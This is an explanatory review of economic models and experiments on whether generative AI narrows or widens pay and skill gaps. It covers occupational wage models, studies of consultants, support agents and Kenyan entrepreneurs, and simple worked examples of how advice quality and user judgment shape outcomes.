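P is the percentage of working time that AI saves. N is the number of newly qualified people who would take the job at current pay, as a percentage of those already in it. σ measures how readily buyers switch to an occupation's output when it gets cheaper, and ε measures how strongly higher pay attracts workers.

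Suppose σ is 2 and ε is 1, and AI saves 20 percent of working time in each of two occupations. If newcomers amount to 5 percent of the workforce in the first occupation and 35 percent in the second, pay rises by 5 percent in the first and falls by 5 percent in the second. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that occupations with nearly the same AI exposure can differ a lot in how many new people could enter.

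To get these numbers for real occupations, they used descriptions of 19,265 tasks in 923 American occupations. They had a language model, GPT-5.2, rate the expertise each task requires from 1 to 5. They then had a model rate the tasks again as if the worker had a capable AI assistant. They also estimated which tasks AI could take over completely and how much time it could save.

Time savings are largest in expert occupations, which widens pay gaps. The number of people AI newly qualifies for an occupation also rises with expertise at first, but it drops sharply near the top. If AI reduced a twelve-year training requirement to ten years, only the few people who already had ten or eleven years of training would newly qualify.

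So in the first version of the model, which has no retraining costs, different parts of the wage scale do well or badly for different reasons:

- Low-paid occupations gain little productivity, but their pay rises somewhat because some of their workers leave for better jobs.
- Upper-middle occupations become much more productive, but they also face a lot of new competition.
- The most expert occupations get large raises because they become more productive and few newcomers can enter.

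On net, wage inequality between occupations rises. Lower entry barriers offset only part of the effect of higher productivity.

Hosseini and Lichtinger build a second version, in which changing occupation takes time. A nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer, even if medicine and law need similar amounts of expertise overall. Looking only at AI's effect on retraining requirements, they find that it reduces long-run wage inequality between occupations by about 9 percent, and that about 80 percent of the reduction happens within nine years.

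The 9 percent figure leaves out the productivity gains that widen inequality, so it is not a forecast of AI's overall effect on inequality. If companies can adopt AI faster than people can change careers, pay gaps between occupations might widen first and narrow only partly later.

The biggest weakness is that language models supplied the ratings. Their ratings of current expertise are stable across several models and correlate strongly with each occupation's education, experience and pay. Hosseini and Lichtinger admit that it is much harder to check a model's judgment of how far AI would lower the expertise required. Data on how people use AI support their distinction between delegating a task and getting help with it, but don't confirm the size of the effects. Their measure also correlates strongly with an independent one that other researchers tested on job postings, but language models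 produced that measure too.

The conclusion that the productivity effect outweighs the effect of simpler tasks also depends on the choice of model. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare their model with another from 2026, by Althoff and Reichardt, in which productivity gains are roughly equal across the wage scale and simpler tasks strongly reduce inequality. Hosseini and Lichtinger's main model leaves out firms' decisions to substitute AI for labor within tasks. When they add substitution, its effect ranges from a large increase in inequality to a decrease, depending on assumptions that nobody can yet settle. They also hold the set of tasks fixed and don't model how fast companies adopt AI.

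Finally, both versions cover only pay gaps between occupations. Hunt and Nunn found that most of the change in inequality in recent decades happened within occupations. If that continues, even a correct answer about the gaps between occupations would leave out most of the change.

### Assistants and autonomous systems

AI's effect on people who work together depends on whether it can act without them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) studies this with a model of a firm in which less knowledgeable people do the ordinary work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, who specialize in solving them. This arrangement saves the experts' time, which is the scarce resource.

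In a law firm, for example, each junior might face ten problems a week and be able to solve eight. If a partner can answer 20 questions a week, one partner can support ten juniors.

Ide and Talamàs first consider AI that can act independently. If it can solve about the same problems as a junior, the best partners can give it the routine work and spend their time on the exceptions it can't handle. These partners gain because AI lets them apply their knowledge to more cases at low cost. The least knowledgeable juniors lose because they now compete with AI for routine work. They also get help from less knowledgeable people than before, because the best partners are busy working with AI. Some of the better juniors move up to solving problems for others.

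With an autonomous system that knows as much as a partner, the least knowledgeable people now gain, because they can get expert help cheaply. The most knowledgeable still gain by using AI for routine work, but the weakest partners go back to doing routine work.

If the AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable workers benefit most. It answers the two hard questions juniors have each week but can't take over their other eight problems. Partners benefit less from it than from an autonomous system, because it can't do routine work for them and it competes with the advice they give.

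A rule that restricted AI to giving advice would help the least knowledgeable people relative to everyone else, but the economy would produce less than it would with autonomous AI.

Ide and Talamàs use this to explain why studies of AI seem to conflict. The experiments that found a leveling effect mostly gave people an AI assistant. Other studies found that AI helped highly skilled workers and replaced less skilled ones, which is what the model predicts for autonomous AI with a junior's knowledge. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies also covered different jobs and firms, which could account for the difference.

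The model is also quite stylized. It assumes that every AI agent has the same amount of knowledge, that knowledge is a single quantity, and that computing power is abundant compared with human time. But even if these details are wrong, the distinction between assistants and autonomous AI limits what an experiment with an assistant can show. Beginners might gain from an assistant this year, then lose out next year if their company adopts an autonomous version of the same software.

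### Which tools make expertise more valuable

Unlike the models so far, which take the technology as given, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, ask which technologies we should want. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they distinguish five types:

- labor-augmenting
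- capital-augmenting
- automating
- expertise-leveling
- new task-creating

Under the definition in Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI*, only technology that creates new tasks is certain to be pro-worker, because the new tasks require new expertise. Automation is definitely not pro-worker. Expertise-leveling technology, which lets a new group of workers do tasks that used to require expertise from another field, can raise or lower the value of expertise, as can the two augmenting types.

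An AI system that helps with diagnosis, for example, could make a nurse practitioner's knowledge of patients more valuable, because the nurse practitioner could use it in more of the work. The same system could reduce the pay of physicians who used to make those diagnoses. If it eventually helped people with no medical training make them too, the nurse practitioner's pay might also fall.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the choice with aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They imagine one AI tool that uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through each repair, so an airline could hire "any kid with a screwdriver". A second tool would recommend tests to a trained mechanic, fill in the paperwork and generate realistic practice cases. Both might cut maintenance costs, but only the second leaves a reason to pay for mechanics'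 training.

Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will more often be useful as a collaborator than as a replacement. A tool that replaces an expert has to work almost perfectly, but an expert who uses a tool can catch its mistakes. This argument is reasonable for unreliable AI, but it weakens as AI becomes more reliable. They also don't expect companies to choose collaboration on their own, because leading firms see more profit in automating expertise. At an event run by the Hamilton Project, the Brookings program that published the essay, Acemoglu said of new task creation that "this is not the direction that AI is going".

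The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition of "pro-worker" is confused. As AEI's *The mirage of pro-worker AI via public policy* (2026) summarizes his objection, expertise is valuable partly because not everyone has it. A tool that spreads expertise can therefore make many workers more capable while lowering the market value of that expertise. I expect the people who gain access to the expertise to call such a tool pro-worker and the people who already had it to disagree.

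 The two groups would both be right about their own pay.

### Leveling within a job, widening between jobs

These models show how AI can narrow one pay gap while widening another. Suppose a company's two support agents earn $12 and $18 an hour, and its engineers earn $50. After the company adopts AI, the agents earn $15 and $16, because the software supplies much of the knowledge that only the better agent used to have. The engineers earn $65, because AI does the easier parts of their work and few other people can do the rest. The gap between the two agents falls from $6 to $1, while the gap between the average agent and an engineer grows from $35 to $49.50. Studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they compare workers within one occupation or across occupations.

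The result could easily have been the opposite. If AI had made engineering easy enough for the support agents to learn, more people would have become engineers and the gap between the occupations might have closed. In the theory, the effect on pay gaps depends on which tasks AI takes over, how many more people become able to do the remaining ones, and whether the AI still needs someone to work with. Answering those questions requires evidence about particular jobs.

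## Experiments in which weaker workers gained most

The idea that generative AI helps weaker workers most became popular in 2023, largely because of two experiments. OpenAI has since replaced the models they used, so the exact size of the gains matters less now than which workers gained most.

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated program, so that signing up took both groups the same effort. Experienced people from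 the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

People without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task. Access to ChatGPT cut that by about 11 minutes and raised grades by 0.45 standard deviations. People who had done badly on the first task improved by one or two points, while people who had done well stayed at about the same grade, so the gap in quality narrowed. The gap in speed didn't narrow, because both groups saved around ten minutes.

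The second experiment tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which first circulated in 2023. About half of the consultants worked on a case that the researchers had chosen because AI would get it wrong, and the AI misled many of them. The other 385 did tasks that GPT-4 handled well. They first developed an idea for a new drink without AI. Then they invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch, in 18 steps that included brainstorming, market analysis and a press release. For the shoe task, a third of them worked without AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short lesson in how to use it.

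Graders rated the AI users' work about 32 percent higher than that of consultants without AI. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the drink task improved by 31 percent, and those in the top half by 11 percent. The 2023 draft gave 43 and 17 percent, figures that people still quote. In *centaurs and cyborgs*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, co-author Ethan Mollick compared the effect to the invention of the steam shovel, after which it no longer mattered which miners were good at digging.

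### Catching up or changing places

The 31 and 11 percent figures probably exaggerate the leveling. They compare the AI users' scores on the shoe tasks with their own earlier scores on the drink task and leave out the consultants who worked without AI. Some people in the bottom half had probably had a bad hour and would have done better the next time anyway, and some in the top half had probably been lucky. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes any group of low scorers appear to catch up.

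It could explain a large part of the result, because scores on the drink task predicted later performance poorly. Across all three groups, consultants who scored one point higher on the drink task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks.

Noy and Zhang's experiment doesn't have this problem, because the people without ChatGPT show how far low scorers recover on their own. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.41 in that group and only 0.14 among people with access to ChatGPT. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first grade perfectly predicted the second, and 0 that it didn't help predict it. Luck affected both groups, so it can't explain why the correlation was lower with ChatGPT.

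But a low correlation only means that the first grade stopped predicting the second. The second grades could still vary widely, and in the consulting experiment, quality scores varied more with AI than without it. Their standard deviation was 0.45 points among consultants without AI, 0.61 among those with GPT-4, and 0.52 among those who also had the lesson. GPT-4 seems to have raised everyone's scores and changed who did best, without bringing the consultants closer together. Some of the added variation may have come from how well people used the AI, since the group that had the lesson scored higher on average and varied less than the group with GPT-4 alone.

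"Leveling" can therefore mean that weaker workers catch up, or that results become more equal overall. Most of the evidence is about catching up.

### How an assistant spreads the habits of the best agents

Neither experiment shows what happens when people use AI in their jobs for months. The best early evidence on that is Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of support agents, published in its final form in 2025. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. The AI assistant was based on the even older model GPT-3 and suggested replies that the agents could send, edit or ignore.

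The AI assistant raised the number of cases support workers solved per hour by 0.30, or 15 percent. The workers finished each chat faster and handled more chats at once, while the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed.

The assistant helped the least skilled and least experienced agents most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, success in solving problems and customer satisfaction before the assistant was introduced. With the assistant, the lowest fifth solved 36 percent more cases an hour, while the highest fifth showed no clear change. Agents with less than a month's experience solved 0.7 more cases an hour, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 cases an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

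In this staggered rollout, managers might have given the assistant first to agents who were about to improve anyway. To check, the researchers used the date when anyone on an agent's team first got access, instead of the agent's own date, and the estimated effect rose from 0.30 to 0.55 cases an hour. The company had also run a small pilot in which it gave the assistant to about 25 of 50 agents at random, and the results were similar. But the researchers had no data on the other 25 and had to compare the pilot group with everyone else who lacked the assistant, so the pilot is weaker support than a randomized comparison would be. They also found little sign of regression to the mean, since output rose among strong agents as well as weak ones.

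The Alibaba experiment, which did assign access by lottery, showed a similar pattern in speed. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant made the lowest-ranked fifth of agents respond about 12 percent faster and the top fifth about 9 percent slower. The top fifth's customers also became 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes. Part of the narrowing at Alibaba therefore came from the best agents getting worse. The best agents at the software company also solved a slightly smaller share of problems and had slightly less satisfied customers.

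Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant worked by passing on what the best agents knew. Because its training favored their chats, it could suggest the questions a good agent would ask before proposing a solution. If so, weak agents should have started to write more like strong ones. The researchers measured how similar the two groups' chats were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The similarity was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. This increase is bigger than it looks, because even a top agent's own chats from before and after the assistant arrived had a similarity of only 0.67. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since the customers' questions might have changed too.

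Other results fit this explanation. Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained nearly 25 percent, compared with 10 percent for those who followed the fewest. The time savings were largest for moderately rare problems, which someone in the company had usually solved before, but probably not the agent now facing them. Even beginners knew how to handle common problems such as password resets, and the assistant had few examples of very rare problems to learn from.

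This arrangement is a bad deal for the best agents, who supplied the most valuable examples and got back suggestions based on what they already did. A bonus tied to an agent's own results doesn't increase when a beginner solves a case with a reply modeled on that agent's old chats.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to pay people for contributing to the AI's training. One practical reason is that top agents followed more of the AI's suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Their growing reliance on it leaves fewer original answers for training the next version. One manager told the researchers that some contact centers already have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. But top agents can demand payment for this work only while the company still needs new examples from them.

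### People whom employers have not already selected

Boston Consulting Group hires about 1 percent of its applicants, so even its weaker consultants are unusually capable. This kind of selection makes it hard to tell from experiments inside firms whether AI would narrow the gap between people with different amounts of education. Suppose an employer hires only people who can write a good report. It will hire many graduates and a few people without degrees, and the two groups will write about equally well. An experiment there would find almost no education gap for AI to close, even if the gap among all potential applicants was large.

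Cruces and colleagues therefore ran their experiment outside firms. In late 2025, they recruited adults aged 25 to 45 through survey companies in Argentina. The less-educated group had finished high school but had completed less than half of any further degree, and the more-educated group had completed more than half. Participants replied to an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance store. The email came with a short report containing text, a chart and a table. Participants with AI used an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that already had the report. The content of the reply counted for two thirds of the score and the writing for one third.

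| | Less educated, no AI | More educated, no AI | Less educated, with AI | More educated, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (standard deviations) | 0 | 0.548 | 1.242 | 1.382 |
| Found the root cause of the problem | 50% | 65% | 84% | 88% |
| Average time (minutes) | 10.7 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 8.9 |

AI cut the gap between more- and less-educated people from 0.548 standard deviations to 0.139, or by about three quarters. Less-educated people with AI did much better than more-educated people without it. The gap narrowed in content as well as in writing, so AI did more than correct grammar. As in Noy and Zhang's experiment, the gap in speed did not narrow.

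The remaining gap of 0.139 could be due to chance, but the narrowing is too large for that. These figures measure the effect of having access to the assistant. The effect of using it is probably larger, because about 16 percent of the people who had access didn't use it for the task, and about 13 percent of those who weren't supposed to use AI apparently did.

An AI model, GPT-5-mini, graded the replies, and it might give higher grades to text written by AI regardless of quality. To check this, two economics students graded a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used the assistant. Their grades correlated with the model's at above 0.9.

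Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to the large pay gaps between people with different amounts of education. Its weakness, unlike that of the study of support agents, is that participants had no employer, no colleague to ask, and only about 20 minutes of work. It also gave everyone equal access to the AI and a tutorial, but Cruces and colleagues point to evidence that more-educated workers are more likely to use AI. If so, the gap at work may narrow less than in the experiment, or even widen.

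### When strong performers have no room to improve

A test that is too easy can make AI appear to level performance. If AI lifts a weak performer from 4 to 9 out of 10 and a strong one from 7 to 10, the gap appears to shrink from 3 points to 1. But the strong performer's work might have deserved a 12 if the scale had gone that high.

With AI, about 21 percent of the more-educated participants in Argentina scored in the top band, from 9.75 to 10, compared with 13 percent of the less-educated. The test's ceiling may therefore have hidden more of the more-educated group's gains, and the true remaining gap could be larger than 0.139. But it is unlikely to be as large as the original gap. For the ceiling to explain the whole measured fall of about 0.41 standard deviations, the 21 percent at the top would have to have been, on average, about two standard deviations better than their scores, even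 if the ceiling had hidden nothing in the less-educated group. That is more than the whole benefit of AI for either group.

Ceiling effects matter less in the two 2023 experiments. Someone who got the top grade of 7 on Noy and Zhang's first task couldn't improve, but the average grade with ChatGPT was only about 4.5. The consultants with AI averaged less than 6 out of 10.

The main measure in the support center, cases solved per hour, has no maximum, so even top agents could have scored higher. But the assistant imitated the company's best agents, so they had little to learn from it. A model with more information about the software than any of the agents had might help the best of them too. The finding that top agents gained nothing therefore depends partly on how that assistant worked, and it may not hold for newer ones.

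### Results that come from the AI's own draft

If everyone hands in what the AI wrote, their results will be similar whatever their own abilities. To see how this works, suppose a worker's own draft deserves a grade of s, the AI's draft deserves a, and the worker hands in the better one. The grade is then

max(s, a)

If a, the score the AI's draft deserves, is 5, a worker whose own draft deserves a 3 gains two points, one at 4.5 gains half a point, and one at 6 gains nothing. This looks like the leveling effect, even though nobody has become better at writing. If a newer model writes drafts that deserve a 7, all three workers get a 7. The employer then has no reason to prefer any one of them for this task, and may not need any of them to write drafts.

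Noy and Zhang's results come close to this case. Graders scored ChatGPT's raw output about as highly as the work of people who had used ChatGPT. A third of the people with access said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53 percent said they had edited it, but on average they worked for only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and those who spent longer didn't get better grades. In their review of the research, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and say it points toward automation rather than learning.

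Pasting was also common in Argentina, where 64 percent of replies from people who used the assistant contained a complete copy of text it had written. But the assistant didn't give everyone the same text. Differences in how people used it, such as how much help they asked for and how detailed their instructions were, account for about half of the variation in their scores. These are correlations, so people who were better at the task may also have asked better questions. More-educated people gave the assistant more detailed instructions and were less likely to paste in its whole answer, which may be why a small gap remained.

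The support agents are the best evidence that weaker workers don't catch up merely by pasting in the AI's output. They followed only 38 percent of its suggestions on average and remained responsible for conversations with real customers, and some stayed faster even when the assistant was down.

### Short tasks, and the same task for everyone

In the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, inexperienced people tended to gain most from AI on simple tasks, but the results on complex tasks were mixed. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. The researchers call a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four dimensions: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much context a person needs.

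Researchers have good reasons to choose simple tasks, since strangers on the internet must understand them within minutes and graders must be able to compare the results. But AI can also do such tasks from a short prompt. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that theirs required no knowledge of a particular company and little factual accuracy. When they contacted participants two weeks later, about a third of those who weren't using ChatGPT said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked the specific knowledge their writing required. In the consulting experiment, the researchers went further and tested the shoe tasks beforehand to make sure GPT-4 could produce good answers from simple prompts. Its results are therefore best read as evidence of what happens when AI is good at a task, not of how often it is.

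The support agents did real work, in chats that averaged about 40 minutes, so the study is much better evidence about ordinary jobs. But the product was fairly stable, and the assistant could learn from the company's huge stock of old conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that an assistant might be less useful where the product changes quickly, because it could keep recommending outdated answers.

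All these studies also compared weak and strong workers on the same tasks. This was realistic in the support center, where the company assigned each chat to whoever was free, but less so in professions where juniors and seniors do different work. In the consulting experiment, consultants newer to the firm scored about the same on the shoe tasks as longer-serving colleagues, which suggests the tasks made little use of what consultants learn on the job.

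A beginner who does well in an experiment may still not be given the task at work. Noy and Zhang give the example of an advertising agency, which might have ten junior employees write prompts and edit ChatGPT's output, or might have one senior manager instruct ChatGPT directly. The juniors could do equally well in an experiment in both cases, but in the second the agency would have no reason to hire them.

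## Experiments in which stronger workers gained most

Some experiments have found that AI widens skill gaps, but one widely discussed study is no longer evidence for this. In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper reporting that an AI tool for discovering new materials helped the best scientists most. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor, whom the student had thanked in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on the paper's findings.

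### The same advice, different choices

The best remaining evidence comes from small businesses in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment with 640 owners of businesses such as fast-food joints, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Half of the owners, chosen at random, could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp. The other half got ordinary business guides, which owners rarely use. The guides made it less likely that a difference between the groups would come merely from taking part.

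The researchers then surveyed the owners four times over two months and combined their revenues and profits into one measure. On average, the assistant made no clear difference. But the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The loss is better established than the gain because results vary a lot among successful businesses. Regression to the mean can't explain the pattern, since the researchers compared weak businesses with other weak ones and strong businesses with other strong ones.

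Owners keep their profits, so here a wider performance gap is also a wider income gap. If two owners earned $50 and $200 a month, and the first lost 10 percent while the second gained 15 percent, they would end up with $45 and $230.

Otis and colleagues looked for evidence that the stronger owners asked better questions and found none. Weaker owners were about as likely to use the assistant and sent it slightly more messages, on similar topics. Software the researchers trained to tell the two groups apart from their messages did no better than guessing. The advice the two groups received was also similar, with nearly two dozen suggestions per owner.

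The owners differed in which suggestions they followed. Weaker owners often chose price cuts and advertising, which cost money whether or not they bring in customers. When describing recent changes to their business, about 51 percent of weaker owners with the assistant mentioned one of these, compared with 39 percent of those without it. Stronger owners were more likely to describe changes that suited their particular business, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

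This explanation is less certain than the main result because it comes from an exploratory analysis of what owners wrote about their businesses. Stronger owners may also have had more money to carry out good ideas and survive bad ones. HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* mentions that firms in emerging markets often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes. If money was the main difference, teaching weaker owners to judge advice would not help much.

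### Three ways to combine a person and a machine

Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier*, point out that machines have sometimes reduced the advantage of physical strength, by replacing human effort, and sometimes increased it. A forklift raises the same load whoever drives it, but a bicycle widens a strong rider's lead over a weak one. Generative AI can do either, and its advice can also leave the user worse off.

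Gaps between workers shrink if they can hand in the AI's draft whenever it is better than their own. For example, if one worker's draft deserves a 3, another's deserves a 6, and the AI's deserves a 5, the first worker hands in the AI's draft and the gap falls from 3 points to 1.

**The tool multiplies skill.** If AI instead makes everyone's work 50 percent more valuable, the same two workers go from 3 and 6 points to 4.5 and 9. The gap grows from 3 points to 4.5, but it stays the same in percentage terms because the stronger worker still produces twice as much as the weaker one. The percentage gap grows only if the tool multiplies the stronger worker's output by more than the weaker worker's.

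**The user has to reject bad advice.** Suppose half of the AI's suggestions add $20 to a shop's monthly profit and the other half cost it $30. An owner follows all the good advice and catches a share c of the bad advice before acting on it. The average result per suggestion is

½ × 20 − ½ × (1 − c) × 30 = 15c − 5

With the same assistant and the same suggestions, an owner who catches 90 percent of the bad advice gains $8.50 per suggestion on average, while one who catches 20 percent loses $2. An owner has to catch a third of the bad advice to break even.

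| How the owner treats the advice | Average result per suggestion |
|---|---|
| Follows all of it | −$5.00 |
| Catches 20 percent of the bad advice | −$2.00 |
| Ignores all of it | $0.00 |
| Catches 90 percent of the bad advice | +$8.50 |
| Rejects 90 percent of all advice, good and bad | −$0.50 |

The last row shows why it isn't enough to tell people to be suspicious of AI. They need to be able to distinguish good advice from bad, because an owner who rejects nearly everything also catches 90 percent of the bad advice but loses the good advice with it.

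The Kenyan results look most like this case, because the weaker owners ended up worse off, which would not have happened if AI had only multiplied existing skill. This also helps explain why the average effect was close to zero, since gains for stronger owners and losses for weaker ones can cancel out in the average even when both are large.

### When there is no answer to paste

Many of the leveling results came from written tasks in which people could hand in the AI's own words. Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, instead studied debates, where ChatGPT could only help people prepare. In early 2023, 142 students at two Spanish universities held short one-on-one debates on economic policy, such as whether the state should set rents. Everyone debated once without ChatGPT. Half, chosen at random, then got 20 minutes of training and could use ChatGPT to prepare for the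 remaining rounds, while the rest could use only ordinary internet sources. Three expert judges, who knew nothing about the experiment, scored a recording of each debate.

ChatGPT raised debate scores by an average of 2.2 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Students with merit scholarships scored 11.8 percent higher with it, while the others scored only 1.5 percent higher. ChatGPT helped students without scholarships state their position more clearly, but it didn't make their evidence more credible or their rebuttals better. Roldán-Monés suggests that a debater has to pick out the good arguments and adapt them to whatever the opponent says, rather than just copy an answer.

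The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is thin. Only about 15 percent of the students held scholarships, so the 11.8 percent figure depends on about nine scholarship holders who had ChatGPT and about twelve who didn't. Students who did well in the first round also seemed to gain more, but the paper reports this effect as 0.47 standard deviations in one place and 0.8 in another.

Students with ChatGPT were about 10 percentage points more likely to win against someone without it, but had no advantage against someone who also had it. These estimates are too uncertain to prove much. Still, in a competition, a tool that everyone has can improve people's work without making any of them more likely to win.

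Markets can have the same effect. One of the Kenyan owners, who ran a fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus, asked the assistant how to get ahead of nearby competitors. If every owner there had asked and then cut prices, each would probably have sold little more food and earned less on every meal. A grader who scores each answer separately would miss this shared loss.

The experiment in Argentina also asked people to solve a small business's problem, yet AI closed about three quarters of the gap between more- and less-educated participants. One likely reason is that the assistant in Argentina had a report with the information needed to find the problem's cause, whereas the Kenyan assistant had only what the owner typed. Another is that participants in Argentina only had to write a good answer, while the Kenyan owners had to carry theirs out and wait to see whether customers came.

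The AI model alone cannot explain the different results, because the consultants who invented a shoe also used GPT-4. The studies differ in participants, countries and measures, and no experiment has changed only one of these. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude from a wider set of studies that workers gain more from AI when they know the project and judge their own abilities accurately. Both should help workers decide which of the AI's advice to follow.

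### Outside one's own field

Being good at one job does not necessarily make someone good at judging advice about another. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested this at a large British firm. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, identifies it as IG Group, a trading company, and gives the results. The 78 participants included 12 web analysts, who normally write the company's online articles about investing. The others were 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. Everyone first outlined an article and then wrote it. Chance decided who could use the company's AI tool, and those who had it received these average grades out of 5:

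| | Outline | Finished article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

AI also cut the average time spent writing the article from 87 minutes to 22. Without AI, the web analysts wrote clearly better outlines than the other two groups, and AI reduced that gap. On the finished article, AI brought the marketing specialists up to the analysts' level, but the technology specialists remained about half a point behind.

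The technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), by two business researchers, one of whom co-authored the experiment, describes what participants said in interviews. The technology specialists wrote as if producing technical documentation. They removed "marketing spin", cut articles below the length that works best for search engines, and deleted the lines inviting readers to take action. One data scientist, who had never written such an article, said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

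The rule that the better result counts therefore holds only if somebody recognizes which result is better. A technology specialist who submitted the AI's draft unchanged might have received a higher grade. Pasting the AI's text unchanged can be the right choice for a person who can't judge it, although it looks like a weakness in the leveling experiments.

This experiment is better evidence of a limit to how far AI narrows skill gaps than of AI widening them. The technology specialists may still have come closer to the analysts than they would have without AI. The groups were also small, especially the analysts, and only some of the analysts had the tool.

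Experts can fail to catch bad advice in their own field too. The misleading case in the Boston Consulting Group experiment was about brand strategy, and consultants had to combine spreadsheet figures with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures but missed an important point in the interviews. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that 84.5 percent of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4. Only 60 percent of those who also had a short lesson in using GPT-4 got it right.

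If the AI didn't help any of the consultants who would have failed without it, it misled about one in six of those who would otherwise have been right, and nearly three in ten when they were also given the lesson. These figures don't show whether weaker consultants were easier to mislead, so they aren't evidence about gaps between workers. They do show that well-qualified people can accept a bad answer. The consultants had no obvious way of knowing that this case was different from the shoe task, where relying on GPT-4 worked well. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* is named after this problem, that AI can be good at one task and bad at another that seems equally difficult to a person.

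### Skill with AI, and how much guidance helps

Anand and Idan (2026) argue in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* that using AI well depends more on knowing the tool than on knowing the subject. They had 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, teach themselves about large language models for at least three hours a day over three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. On the exam afterward, the ChatGPT group averaged 56 percent and the other group 48 percent.

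The students who gained most from ChatGPT were good at asking precise questions, checking the answers and refining their requests. Beginners could gain even more than advanced students, but only if they had these skills. Students who had better grades or already knew more about the subject didn't gain noticeably more than others. So ChatGPT didn't widen the usual gap between strong and weak students, though it may have opened a new one based on how well students use AI.

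The study is unclear about how it measured skill with AI. Its methods list this skill among the things students rated in themselves, but its results say the researchers inferred it from students' behavior. High self-ratings may simply reflect confidence. The students who were good with AI also tended to know more about the subject at the start, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. And 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 from the group with it, which makes the comparison of average scores less reliable.

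Candelon and Bojinov reach a different conclusion, based on the IG experiment. Its technology specialists were highly capable with AI tools but lacked basic knowledge of marketing. The two findings are easier to reconcile if skill with AI includes checking its answers, as it does in Anand and Idan's definition. A student can check an explanation of a well-documented technical subject by asking for an example or noticing a contradiction. Someone who has never written for investors will find it much harder to check whether an article will appeal to them.

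Anand and Idan also tested whether guidance could help. Some of the beginners with ChatGPT got a concept map, which listed the main topics and suggested an order for studying them. Others had to study for four hours a day instead of three.

| Beginners with ChatGPT | Average exam score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 38% | 22 points |
| An extra hour a day | 37% | 22 points |
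| Concept map | 45% | 14 points |

The concept map cut the spread by more than a third and raised the average by 7 points, while the extra hour made no difference. The students who were worst at using AI seemed to benefit most from the map. But the evidence for these benefits is statistically weak, and the groups were small. The map came from people who already understood the subject, and in open-ended work, such as running a business, there may be nobody who can write one.

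In the shop example, guidance that helped the weaker owner catch 60 percent of bad advice instead of 20 percent would turn an average loss of $2 per suggestion into a gain of $4. The difference between the two owners would fall from $10.50 to $4.50. Guidance could therefore make AI worth using for the weaker owner, though the stronger owner would still gain more.

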